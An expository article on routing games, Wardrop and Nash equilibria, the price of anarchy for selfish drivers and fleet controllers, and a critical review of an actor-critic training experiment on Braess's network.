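# Independent reinforcement learners in repeated routing games: convergence to equilibrium and the price of anarchy

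## Routing games, equilibrium and the price of anarchy

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic, such as cars on roads or data on the internet. Players choose routes through a network whose links get slower as more traffic uses them, and each player tries to shorten only its own journey. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed the simplest example in 1920, John Wardrop gave the standard definition of equilibrium in 1952, and around 2000 computer scientists began to prove limits on how much travel time selfish routing can waste.

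In a repeated routing game, the same players choose routes through the same network in every round. A single round is called the stage game. The players can be learning programs, which need no map of the network or knowledge of the other players because they can try a route, record the travel time and adjust. Game theory predicts the equilibrium where play should settle and how much worse the total travel time will then be than the best possible. Whether programs that learn only from their own travel times reach this equilibrium is a separate question.

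### Network, cost and user equilibrium

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, starts from a set of points and one-way links between them. Each link e has a cost function c_e(x), the time it takes to cross the link when an amount x of traffic uses it. The function may be flat or rising, never falling. A fixed amount of traffic must get from a start to a destination, and large networks have many such pairs. A flow f states how much of the traffic takes each route. A route costs the sum of its links' costs, and the social cost of the flow is the total travel time of all traffic:

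C(f) = Σ_e f_e · c_e(f_e),

where f_e is the amount on link e. The flow with the lowest social cost is the social optimum.

Suppose there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on the speed of any link. In a user equilibrium, also called a Wardrop equilibrium, every route in use is at least as fast as any alternative between the same two points, so nobody has a reason to switch. A network may have several such equilibria, but Roughgarden shows that they all have the same social cost. That cost is generally not the minimum. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) attributes this to users not bearing their external costs. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone on it but bears only a small part of the added delay.

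Pigou's network has two parallel links and one unit of traffic. The first link always takes time 1. The second takes time x when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. As long as x is below 1, the second link is faster, so drivers keep moving to it until they are all there and every journey takes 1, giving a social cost of 1. A planner would minimise the social cost, x·x + (1 − x)·1. Its derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, and sending half the traffic along each link gives a social cost of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Selfish drivers would not keep to this split, because the first link takes 1 while the second takes only 1/2.

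The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum, here 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. It depends heavily on how sharply links slow down as traffic increases. If the second link takes x^p instead of x, the equilibrium cost stays at 1 while the optimum falls towards 0 as p grows, so the ratio has no upper limit.

Dietrich Braess found a stranger case in 1968, in which a new road makes every driver's trip longer. In Roughgarden's version, one unit of traffic travels from s to t, through either v or w. The links s–v and w–t take time x, where x is the amount of traffic on the link, and the links v–t and s–w always take 1. Drivers split evenly, and each spends 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. If a link that takes no time is added from v to w, the route s–v–w–t is never slower than the other two and usually faster. All the traffic ends up on it, and each driver spends 1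 + 0 + 1 = 2.

The best routing does not use that road. If a is the traffic on s–v and b is the traffic on w–t, the social cost is a² + b² + (1 − a) + (1 − b). This is lowest at a = b = 1/2, which leaves no traffic for the middle link. In each round the optimum is therefore 1.5 and the user equilibrium is 2, so the ratio is again 4/3.

### Three kinds of player

Treating each driver as too small to affect congestion is a simplification. A second version of the game has a finite number of vehicles, each of which must take a single route and is large enough to slow the links it uses. Equilibrium here means Nash equilibrium, in which no vehicle can shorten its travel time by changing only its own route. Unlike a driver in the first version, a vehicle must count the congestion it would add to a new route.

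With individual vehicles, equilibrium no longer determines the social cost. Suppose two vehicles of half a unit each use Pigou's network. If both take the second link, each has a travel time of 1, and switching to the first link would not change it. If they take different links, the vehicle on the first link has a travel time of 1, and switching would not change it either, because the second link would then be full. Both situations are Nash equilibria, but their social costs are 1 and 3/4, respectively.

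The third kind of player is a controller, which routes a divisible share of the traffic to minimise that share's travel time. In *Fighting for Routes*, Roman and Turrini (2023) have in mind companies with fleets of autonomous taxis. A controller considers the delay its own vehicles cause one another but ignores the delay they cause other fleets. One controller with all the traffic therefore chooses the social optimum, while very many tiny controllers behave like ordinary drivers. On Pigou's network, a few equal controllers produce an outcome between these two. Theory for this version was developed late. Roughgarden reports that researchers first claimed that the limits for tiny drivers also held for controllers, until others found counterexamples on networks with several start–destination pairs.

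### One network, or the worst of all networks

The value 4/3 appeared twice because it is an upper bound. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size or shape, provided that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and costs are linear, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b at least zero.

A short proof fixes every link's travel time at its value in the equilibrium flow f. The traffic already uses the fastest routes at those times, so moving it to the routes of the optimal flow g would not reduce the total travel time, which gives C(f) ≤ Σ_e c_e(f_e)·g_e. The right-hand side equals the optimal total travel time C(g) plus the sum of a_e(f_e − g_e)g_e over all links. Since (f_e − g_e)g_e is at most f_e²/4 for any g_e, that sum is at most C(f)/4. Therefore C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, or C(f) ≤ (4/3)·C(g).

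Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) showed in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* that, with linear costs, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 when each vehicle carries one unit on a single route. The bound rises to about 2.618 if the vehicles carry different amounts. Four vehicles on a triangle with corners u, v and w are enough to reach 5/2. The links u–v, u–w, v–w and w–v each take as many time units as there are vehicles on them, and the links back to u are free. One vehicle travels from u to v, one from u to w, one from v to w and one from w to v. If all go directly, each trip takes 1 time unit, for a total of 4, which is both the optimum and an equilibrium. If all go through the third corner, two trips take 3 and two take 2, for a total of 10. This is also an equilibrium, because no vehicle can save time by switching. For example, the trip from u to v takes 3, and it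 would still take 3 on the direct link, where the vehicle would be the third.

Both upper bounds are tight, and Sakos (2025) derives them in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*. They depend on a and b being nonnegative. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, drop this condition but keep every travel time positive and increasing in the load. They find games between two players with two strategies each in which the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

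The worst-case price of anarchy for a class of networks is a poor predictor of the price of anarchy in any one of them. If the traffic in Braess's network with the middle link is halved, all of it still takes the route s–v–w–t, each journey lasts 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and no other routing does better. The price of anarchy of this network at this level of traffic is therefore exactly 1, although the upper bound for linear costs is still 4/3. The literature uses "price of anarchy" for both numbers. Roman and Turrini, for example, derive a worst-case formula for a given number of controllers, then call its value the "predicted PoA" for a simulation on one particular Braess network. Predicting the price of anarchy for that network requires solving that network, and the result may differ from the worst-case value.

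### Why play might settle

Optimism about learning in these games rests mostly on the potential function, a single function whose change equals the change in a player's cost whenever that player alone changes its choice. Robert Rosenthal found one in 1973 for vehicles of equal size. His function sums the costs c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … on each link e, up to the number of vehicles now on it, and then adds these sums over all links. A vehicle that switches routes removes the last term on each link it leaves and adds one term on each link it joins, so the potential changes by exactly the change in that vehicle's travel time. Every selfish improvement therefore lowers the potential. Because there are only finitely many ways to arrange the vehicles, the improvements must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

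When each driver is negligibly small, an integral replaces the sum in the potential, and the user equilibria are exactly the flows that minimise it. On Pigou's network the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x), and selfish rerouting steadily lowers it until x = 1, but the social cost, x² + (1 − x), is lowest at x = 1/2.

Controllers need a different potential function from tiny drivers. Roman and Turrini use the drivers' potential for both, which cannot be right, because minimizing it gives x = 1 for a lone controller on Pigou's network, while by their own account that controller picks the optimum. With linear costs, a correct potential is the sum over links of a_e(X_e² + Σ_r x_{r,e}²)/2 + b_e·X_e, where x_{r,e} is the traffic that controller r puts on link e and X_e is the total traffic on that link. With one controller, this equals the social cost. As the controllers become many and tiny, the inner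 sum vanishes, leaving the drivers' potential. The construction generally fails with curved cost functions.

Even where a potential exists, the convergence argument assumes that players move one at a time and only make changes that improve their outcomes. Learning programs usually move simultaneously, in fixed-size steps based on noisy estimates. Piliouras and colleagues prove that with large enough steps, play can become chaotic and average travel time can exceed its equilibrium level, even when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, the best-behaved case in the theory. However, they also show that the worst equilibria, which make upper bounds such as 5/2 tight, are unstable under natural learning rules, so play from almost any starting point moves away from them.

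### Learning from travel times

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which it tries to maximise over time. In a routing game, the action is a route or, for a controller, a division of its traffic among routes, and the reward is the negative of the travel time. The state may be the load on each link in the previous round, or it may contain no information. When players can react to earlier rounds, they can enforce arrangements that would not hold in a single round, so the repeated game has many more equilibria than the stage game.

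The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Many methods also keep a value estimate, a running guess at the reward that will follow from a state or an action. A simple version corrects the guess after each try by a fraction of the error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

The fraction α is the learning rate. The program also has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse. Otherwise it would never detect that a route it stopped using has become fast.

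An independent reinforcement learner updates its policy from its own rewards and treats the other learners as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that this is sound when all the other players keep to fixed policies that depend only on the current state. The learner then faces an ordinary single-player problem, whose best policy is exactly its best response to the others, and the usual convergence guarantees for one learner apply. Once the others learn too, their policies change, so these guarantees no longer apply.

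Pigou's network shows how learners' estimates become outdated as other learners adapt. While the traffic splits evenly, a learner finds that the second link has a travel time of 1/2. Other learners find the same thing and move there, until the travel time rises to 1. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first learner's estimate is still only about 0.83 after ten more trips on that link, because it still gives weight to the earlier, shorter times. The learner's own choices also change the travel times, which makes the others' estimates outdated.

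### Convergence and cost

Anyone who runs such learners can ask whether play reached equilibrium and how close the cost came to the predicted one. Reaching equilibrium does not determine the cost. For example, the four vehicles on the triangle can be in equilibrium at a cost of either 4 or 10. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that when a game has several equilibria, describing play as "converged" does not indicate how well it performs.

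Matching the equilibrium cost also does not imply equilibrium, even on Pigou's network. The social cost there is 1 − x + x², which equals 1 both at the equilibrium x = 1 and at x = 0, where everyone takes the slow link. Learners that all switched links together every round would therefore produce a constant cost of 1 without ever settling. Exploitability, the most that any player could save by deviating alone, distinguishes the two states. It is zero at x = 1 and nearly 1 at x = 0, where a driver who switched would avoid almost all of the travel time.

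## The cost predicted when a few controllers share a network

Roman and Turrini derived a formula for how much travel time a few controllers waste, then trained learning programs on Braess's network to see whether the wasted time would match the formula. The formula is correct for that network, but some of the theory they built around it is wrong, including the potential function and the claim that the formula covers the worst case.

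### The network control game

*Fighting for Routes* introduces the network control game, in which each controller decides which routes its vehicles know about, and the vehicles then choose selfishly among those routes. A navigation app that suggests three routes leaves its users some choice, while an autonomous taxi may get only one route from its operator. Roman and Turrini argue that a controller gains nothing by offering a vehicle more than one route, so they analyse controllers that offer only one. Each controller then decides only how to divide its traffic among the routes. This is a splittable congestion game, which game theorists have studied since the early 1990s, so their theorems apply.

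Roman and Turrini call the game proportional when each of N controllers has exactly 1/N of the traffic between every pair of points.

### Equilibrium on Pigou's network

On Pigou's network, let X be the amount of traffic on the variable link, which takes time X^p, while the constant link always takes 1. If controller r puts x_r of its 1/N on the variable link, its cost is

x_r · X^p + (1/N − x_r).

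Suppose the controller moves a little more traffic to the variable link. Each unit it moves saves the 1 it would have spent on the constant link and spends X^p instead. It also slows the x_r that the controller already has on the variable link, which adds p · x_r · X^(p−1). The controller has no reason to move anything further when

X^p + p · x_r · X^(p−1) = 1.

A tiny driver would ignore the middle term, and a planner in charge of all the traffic would have X there in place of x_r. Since every controller faces the same equation, they all choose the same x_r, which must be X/N. Substituting this gives X^p · (1 + p/N) = 1, and so

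X = (1 + p/N)^(−1/p).

The social cost is 1 − X + X^(p+1), which simplifies to 1 − pX/(N + p). In Theorem 1, Roman and Turrini divide this cost by its value for N = 1, the social optimum.

When p = 1, the total traffic X on the variable link is N/(N + 1). One controller sends half the traffic there, two send 2/3 and three send 3/4. The social costs are 3/4, 7/9 and 13/16, so the ratios to the optimum are 1, 28/27 and 13/12. As N grows, X approaches 1 and the ratio approaches the 4/3 of selfish drivers. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) credits Haurie and Marcotte (1985) with proving that, in general, controllers approach the user equilibrium as each one's share vanishes.

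These numbers also hold for some unequal shares. With two controllers and p = 1, each controller sends 1/3 of a unit over the variable link if it has that much traffic, so every division that gives both at least 1/3 of the traffic has a social cost of 7/9, the highest of any division on this network. If one controller has less than 1/3, it sends all its traffic over the variable link, and the larger one sends half of its own. The total on that link is then below 2/3, and the social cost is lower. With three controllers, each must have at least 1/4 of the traffic for the cost to be the same as with equal shares.

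Vehicles in a smaller fleet travel faster on average. If two controllers have 60% and 40% of the traffic, both put 1/3 of a unit on the variable link and save the same total time, but the smaller one spreads the saving over fewer vehicles. The average travel time is 0.72 in the smaller fleet and 0.81 in the larger one. Roman and Turrini conclude that passengers who could choose their controller would keep moving to smaller ones until all the shares were equal.

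### From Pigou's network to Braess's

The training experiment uses a version of Braess's network in which vehicles can cross the middle link in both directions, giving four routes from s to t. Crossing takes no time, so v and w are in effect the same place, and the network is equivalent to two Pigou networks in series. In each half, a controller chooses between a variable link and a constant link. Its choice in one half does not restrict its choice in the other, and its total cost is the sum of its costs in the two halves. Every social cost is therefore twice the Pigou value, and the ratios stay the same.

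The equilibrium would not change if the middle link ran only from v to w. Vehicles that took the constant link out of s would then have to take the variable link into t, so a controller could not keep most of its traffic off both variable links. At equilibrium, every controller already sends at least half of its traffic over each variable link, so this restriction has no effect.

If the controllers play the equilibrium of the stage game in each of 100 rounds, the predicted costs are as follows.

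| Equal controllers | Linear costs: ratio to optimum | Linear costs: total over 100 rounds | Quadratic costs: ratio to optimum | Quadratic costs: total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 150 | 1 | 123.0 |
| 2 | 1.037 | 155.6 | 1.051 | 129.3 |
| 3 | 1.083 | 162.5 | 1.122 | 138.0 |
| 10 | 1.223 | 183.5 | 1.378 | 169.6 |
| Limit of very many | 1.333 | 200 | 1.626 | 200 |

The user equilibrium has a cost of 200, the highest that any division of the traffic can produce. With linear costs, the predictions for one and two controllers differ by only 5.6, on a scale from 150 to 200.

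Braess's paradox already appears with two controllers. Without the middle link, any number of equal controllers split their traffic evenly between the two remaining routes, at a total cost of 150 with linear links and 125 with quadratic ones. Opening the link raises these costs to 155.6 and 129.3 for two controllers. With quadratic links, a lone controller instead sends about 15% of its traffic across the middle link and lowers the total cost from 125 to 123.0.

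### Controllers as Cournot firms

With linear costs, controller r's cost on Pigou's network can also take the form

1/N − x_r · (1 − X).

The controller cannot change 1/N, so minimising its cost means maximising x_r · (1 − X). This is a firm's profit in the textbook Cournot model, in which N firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firm's output is x_r, production costs nothing and the price is 1 − X. In the routing game, 1 − X is the time a vehicle saves by taking the variable link instead of the constant one. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/(N + 1). Each controller has enough vehicles to send that amount over the variable link, because its share, 1/N, is larger.

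The firms' combined profit, X(1 − X), equals the total time saved compared with sending everyone along the constant link. A monopolist earns 1/4, two firms earn 2/9 between them, three earn 3/16, and under perfect competition the profit is zero. The routing game has no consumers to benefit from lower prices, which are the usual reason economists welcome competition, so the lost profit is lost time, and a cartel that restricted total output to 1/2 would achieve the social optimum. If p is not 1, the price becomes 1 − X^p and the game is still Cournot, but with a curved demand function.

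### The potential function

Roman and Turrini wrongly state in Proposition 1 that every network control game has the same potential function as the drivers' game. If this were true, the predicted cost on Braess's network would be 200 for any number of controllers, which contradicts Theorem 1.

The proof wrongly equates the change in this potential with the change in the controller's travel time. The potential includes the congestion that rerouted vehicles meet on their new links but omits the delay they cause the controller's other vehicles. Suppose a lone controller on Pigou's network with linear travel times moves from an even split to putting all its vehicles on the variable link. The drivers' potential, X²/2 + 1 − X, falls from 0.625 to 0.5, while the controller's travel time rises from 0.75 to 1.

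A short calculation shows when an exact potential exists. Its derivative with respect to x_r would have to equal the derivative of controller r's cost with respect to x_r. Differentiating a smooth function by x_r and then by x_s gives the same result as differentiating in the opposite order, so the controllers' costs have to pass the same test. On a link with travel time c(X), controller r pays x_r · c(X), and the derivative is

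c(X) + x_r · c′(X).

Differentiating this by x_s gives c′(X) + x_r · c″(X). Starting with controller s instead gives c′(X) + x_s · c″(X). The two expressions agree for all loads only if c″ is zero, meaning the travel time is linear.

For c(X) = aX + b, both expressions equal a, so controller r's derivative is aX + a·x_r + b. For each link, integrating this gives the drivers' potential plus a · Σ_r x_r²/2. Cominetti and colleagues had published this potential in 2009. For equal controllers on Pigou's network, it becomes (1 + 1/N) · X²/2 + 1 − X, which is lowest at X = N/(N + 1), in agreement with Theorem 1.

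For c(X) = X², the expressions are 2X + 2x_r and 2X + 2x_s. They differ whenever two controllers have different amounts of traffic on the link, so no exact potential exists for quadratic costs with two or more controllers. This is true even if the controllers have equal shares, because they can still divide their traffic differently before they settle.

A weaker substitute exists for equal controllers with the same start and destination. Cominetti and colleagues show that the total equilibrium flow minimises the social cost plus N − 1 times the drivers' potential, even when costs are curved. They therefore call the game a potential game, but with curved costs the function only locates the equilibrium and does not track what one controller gains by changing its routes.

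Another substitute comes from the Cournot form of the game. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives an ordinal potential for Cournot firms with constant marginal cost, a function that rises exactly when the firm that changes its output gains, though not by the same amount. For Pigou's network with a quadratic link, this function is x_1 · x_2 · … · x_N · (1 − X²), provided that every controller has some traffic on the variable link. Controllers that move one at a time and only make improvements therefore cannot cycle there. The argument does not extend directly to Braess's network, because a controller could accept a loss in one half of the network for a larger gain in the other, and the sum of the two halves' functions could then fall.

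Theorem 1 also relies on the false claim that all equilibria of a game with an exact potential have the same social cost. The four vehicles on the triangle play such a game, which has equilibria with social costs of 4 and 10. The prediction for the experiment still holds because equal controllers with a common start and destination have only one equilibrium, a result that Cominetti and colleagues credit to Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993).

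For other network control games, Roman and Turrini's claim that all equilibria have the same social cost no longer has a valid proof, except when costs are linear. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2015) uses a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one equilibrium exists if costs are increasing and convex. But a game may have several equilibria with different amounts of traffic on the links, even when all players face the same travel times, according to *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018).

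### The worst case over all networks

Roman and Turrini present Theorem 1 as the worst-case price of anarchy for all networks whose costs are polynomials of degree at most p. An earlier version, *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (Roman and Turrini, 2021), gives the same formula as an upper bound. Both versions study only Pigou's network and justify this with a theorem from *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002). That theorem shows that very simple networks already produce the worst ratio for a given class of cost functions, but it applies to drivers who each make up a negligible share of the traffic, not to controllers.

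Some networks with two parallel links have a worse ratio than the one in Theorem 1. Suppose two equal controllers share a network whose variable link takes 2X/3 instead of X. When both send all their traffic there, each controller's marginal cost is (2/3) · (1 + 1/2) = 1, the same as on the constant link, so neither has a reason to switch. The equilibrium cost is 2/3. The optimum puts 3/4 of the traffic on the variable link and costs 5/8, so the ratio is 16/15, or about 1.067, compared with 28/27, or about 1.037, in Theorem 1.

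Cominetti and colleagues prove that with linear costs, a common start and destination and N equal controllers, the worst-case ratio is exactly

4N² / ((N + 1)(3N − 1)).

This is 16/15 for two controllers and 9/8 for three. Theorem 1 gives only 13/12 for three, so its value is too low to bound all networks, though it is exact for Pigou's network with cost x^p and for the Braess network made of two such parts.

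When controllers have equal shares of the traffic and a common start and destination, their equilibrium cost never exceeds that of the user equilibrium, and it never falls as the number of controllers rises. Cominetti and colleagues prove this for both linear and nonlinear costs, and neither result depends on the faulty potential.

Without these restrictions, controllers can do worse than selfish drivers. In one example by Cominetti and colleagues, two streams of one unit each can use a shared link whose travel time equals the traffic on it. One stream consists of drivers who are each a negligible part of the traffic, and their private alternative takes 1.9. A single controller routes the other stream, and its private alternative takes 2.8. At equilibrium, all the drivers use the shared link, while the controller puts 0.9 there and 0.1 on its private link, for a total travel time of 3.89.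 The optimum sends the drivers to their private link and the controller's whole stream to the shared one, for a total of 2.9. The equilibrium total is about 1.341 times the optimum, slightly above 4/3.

If the fleet's vehicles chose selfishly instead, all of them would take the shared link, 0.1 of the other stream would leave it, and the total would be 3.80. Drivers in the other stream have a travel time of 1.9 in both cases, so the controller's coordination hurts only the fleet. The controller takes some vehicles off the shared link to speed up the rest, but drivers from the other stream take their place.

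Cominetti and colleagues prove that, with linear costs, the ratio is at most (3N + 1)/(2N + 2) for N controllers with any shares on any network. This bound is 7/6 for two controllers, 5/4 for three and 4/3 for five, and it approaches 3/2 as N grows. A ratio above 4/3 therefore requires at least six controllers. In the example, even with the private travel times tuned to make the ratio as large as possible, it exceeds 4/3 only when 94 or more equal controllers replace the tiny drivers.

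The bounds grow quickly when costs are curved. For quadratic costs and any number of controllers, the same paper's upper bound is about 2.56, compared with 1.63 for tiny drivers. *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games* (Roughgarden and Schoppmann, 2015) later established the best possible guarantee for every class of cost functions meeting mild technical conditions. The guarantee also covers correlated equilibria, in which players follow recommendations based on a shared random signal and none gains by deviating.

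### The 4/3 figure for small numbers of learners

Garrido-Merchán takes the 4/3 from Pigou's network and writes that a population of independently trained agents will overload a shared resource "by exactly this factor". The equilibrium cost is exactly 4/3 of the optimal cost if each agent is negligibly small, an excess of 33%. With two equal controllers the excess is only 3.7%, with three it is 8.3%, and it takes six to pass half of the 33%. Later in the same work, Garrido-Merchán writes "at most this factor" about a fleet of selfish agents whose training method has a regret guarantee, and this wording is also correct for equal controllers on Pigou's network.

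The difference matters because Garrido-Merchán recommends the price of anarchy as a diagnostic. If the gap between independent learners and a central planner matches that price, the system is working as specified, and a larger gap indicates a failure of learning. If the standard is 4/3, two controllers that settle at a total cost of 200 on the linear Braess network would pass. Yet either controller could cut its own travel time by an eighth by moving half its vehicles from each variable link to the constant link beside it. The right standard for two controllers on that network is a total cost of 155.6.

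## Actor-critic controllers on Braess's network

Roman and Turrini tested their formula by training controllers on Braess's network. They described the experiment briefly in a 2021 preprint and more fully in *Fighting for Routes* (2023). In both, they conclude that the learned costs are close to the predicted ones.

### The training runs

One, two or three controllers with equal shares of the traffic repeatedly play a 100-round game. In each round, a controller observes the flow on every link and then divides its vehicles among the four routes from s to t. Its reward is the negative of its own vehicles' total travel time, with no discounting across rounds. Roman and Turrini ran the game with linear and with quadratic costs, six settings in all, and averaged each over three seeds.

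The neural network has two fully connected layers of 32 units and a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) layer, a recurrent layer that can carry information from one round to the next. The design comes from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on learners in social dilemmas. Roman and Turrini trained the network with Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), using a standard implementation in the open-source software library Ray. They accessed Ray in January 2021, when A3C was almost five years old. Anyscale's *RLlib Algorithms*, an older manual for Ray's learning tools, already suggests a different algorithm for faster training.

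The two versions describe the settings differently. The preprint gives a batch size of 30,000, which is 300 complete games if this counts rounds, as it does in Ray. *Fighting for Routes* instead mentions "default parameter settings", and the default batch in Anyscale's *RLlib Training APIs* is 200 rounds, or two games. Roman and Turrini may have repeated the runs for the journal, or meant that every setting except the batch size was at its default.

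Neither version explains how the network's output becomes a division of traffic among four routes, or whether the controllers share one network or train separate ones. The code would answer both questions. A peer reviewer of *Fighting for Routes* asked for it so that others could replicate the findings. The authors replied that it was on GitHub but that they had chosen not to reference it in the article.

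### How an actor-critic learns

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2016) introduced A3C for a single learner. The actor is the learner's policy π. Without discounting, the critic V is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come from the current state.

1. The actor draws an action at random from its policy. For actions that vary continuously, the network of Mnih and colleagues outputs a mean and a variance, and the program draws the action from the normal distribution with those values. The random variation provides the exploration.
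2. After k rounds, the program adds up the rewards r and lets the critic estimate the rest: R = r_t + … + r_(t+k−1) + V(s_(t+k)). If the game has ended, the last term is zero.
3. The program subtracts what the critic had predicted before the action. The difference, A = R − V(s_t), is an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour.
4. The program changes the policy's weights by α · A · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The program also adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (R − V(s_t))².

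Suppose two controllers with linear costs each send 1/4 of a unit, half of their vehicles, over each variable link. This is the social optimum, and each controller's cost is 0.75 per round. With ten rounds left, an accurate critic predicts a total reward of −7.5. One actor then draws 3/8 instead of 1/4 for each variable link, which is the best reply to a rival that sends 1/4. Its cost in that round falls to about 0.719. If the rival does not react and the other nine rounds go as before, R is about −7.469 and the advantage is +0.031.

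The update therefore makes the larger flow more likely. The rival has the same incentive, and the gain from a further increase shrinks as both send more. The gain reaches zero when each sends 1/3, which is the equilibrium of the stage game.

"Asynchronous" refers to how the program gathers experience. Mnih and colleagues ran 16 workers in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and these updated one shared set of weights without waiting for one another. A single worker's successive experiences resemble each other, which can make training unstable, whereas parallel workers meet a variety of states at any one time. In the routing game, the controllers still all choose simultaneously in every round.

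Mnih and colleagues found that a wide range of learning rates gave good scores on five Atari games from every random starting point. But those games do not adapt to the player. In the routing game, a controller's rivals change their policies as they learn. Each parallel copy contains the same rivals, so adding copies does not make the controller's environment more stable.

### Learned and predicted costs

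The evidence for Roman and Turrini's conclusion comes from all six settings together. Their formula predicts a total cost for each setting from the cost type and the number of controllers, with no parameters to fit to the results. The controllers had no access to the formula and learned only from their own travel times. According to both versions of the paper, the total cost came close to the prediction in each setting. If so, dividing the same traffic among more learners made it slower. In *Fighting for Routes*, Roman and Turrini conclude that companies using such learners to ease congestion would need further incentives to cooperate.

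They present the results as learning curves and do not report, in the text, the final costs, the spread between seeds, the length of training, or the controllers' individual costs and route shares. Without these numbers, "close" is hard to judge, because the competing predictions are also close to one another. Two selfish controllers should exceed the optimum by only 5.6 with linear costs and 6.3 with quadratic ones. For three controllers, the differences are 12.5 and 15.0, so selfish play is easier to distinguish from cooperation in those runs.

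The run with one controller helps to separate selfishness from poor learning. A lone controller should reach the social optimum, so any excess over it must come from imperfect optimisation, such as too little training or continued exploration. For example, if the lone controller had ended at 153 instead of 150 with linear costs, an excess of 5.6 with two controllers would be weak evidence of selfish routing.

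Exploration alone could produce an excess of this kind. A3C usually adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, to keep the actor from settling too early. The default weight in Anyscale's manual is 0.01. Suppose a controller's flow on a variable link follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If travel time is linear in flow, this variation adds σ² to the controller's expected travel time in that half of the network, while the bonus contributes 0.01 · ln σ. The controller does best at σ² = 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07.

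If N controllers vary their flows independently, the variance of the total flow on each variable link is 0.005N. Over two such links and 100 rounds, this adds about N to the social cost. The average cost would then be 151 instead of 150 with one controller, and 157.6 instead of 155.6 with two. For continuous actions, Mnih and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, which would make this increase a hundred times smaller. According to Anyscale, Ray keeps exploration on by default and schedules no separate evaluation, so a curve recorded with those settings would include the added cost.

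With several controllers, poor learning can also lower the social cost, because controllers that have not yet learned to use the variable links as heavily as selfish play requires keep those links faster for everyone. An even split among the four routes puts half the traffic on each variable link, which is the optimum with linear costs. A lone controller that starts near an even split would therefore have little to learn except to stop varying its choices. The quadratic setting is a slightly harder test, because the even split costs 125, which is 2 above the optimum, and the controller has to learn a better split.

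Random play can also resemble equilibrium. Suppose that in every round, each controller draws a new division of its vehicles among the four routes, uniformly at random from all possible divisions. The fraction of its vehicles on a variable link then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/20. For N independent controllers, the expected social cost over 100 rounds is 150 + 10/N with linear costs and 125 + 15/N with quadratic costs.

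| Equal controllers | Linear: predicted at equilibrium | Linear: random play | Quadratic: predicted at equilibrium | Quadratic: random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 160 | 123.0 | 140 |
| 2 | 155.6 | 155 | 129.3 | 132.5 |
| 3 | 162.5 | 153.3 | 138.0 | 130 |

Two controllers that have learned nothing can thus come within 0.6 of the linear prediction, so a close match for two controllers alone would not rule out this kind of random play. As the number of controllers rises, the equilibrium cost rises, but the cost of random play falls because the controllers' independent choices partly cancel out. The close match that Roman and Turrini report for one, two and three controllers would therefore rule it out.

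### Memory and cooperation

The formula assumes that the controllers play the equilibrium of the stage game in every round. Controllers that can react to the past have other options. Those in the experiment observed the flows on the links, so even without memory they could have responded to what had just happened. Their LSTM layer also carries numbers from round to round and learns what to keep, overwrite or pass on, so they could respond to events many rounds earlier.

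Memory does not always improve performance. When Mnih and colleagues trained A3C for four days on 57 Atari games, adding an LSTM raised the mean score from 497% to 623% of the human level but lowered the median from 117% to 113%. A controller can play the stage equilibrium without memory because the equilibrium requires the same division of traffic in every round. Memory matters here because it lets a controller punish a rival that sends too much traffic over the variable links.

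The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, describes which outcomes such threats can sustain. Roughly, if the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, an outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player does better than the worst the others could force on it.

Two controllers with linear costs could sustain cooperation with a threat. Each sends 1/4 over each variable link, and if either ever deviates, both send 1/3 from then on. While they cooperate, each has a cost of 0.75 per round. A controller that switches to 3/8 lowers its cost by 0.031 for one round, but its cost then rises to 0.778 in every later round, which is 0.028 more than under cooperation. Two rounds of punishment cancel the gain. In an endless game, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if each controller weights the next round's cost at least 9/17 (about 53%) as much as the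 current round's.

The experiment had a fixed end after 100 rounds, which undermines the threat. No round follows round 100, so deviations there cannot be punished and both controllers should play the stage equilibrium. There is only one stage equilibrium, so their choice in round 100 cannot depend on what happened earlier. This means that a deviation in round 99 cannot be punished either, and the same reasoning extends back to round 1. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium, one in which every threat would be worth carrying out, is therefore to repeat the stage equilibrium 100 times, at a total cost of 155.6.

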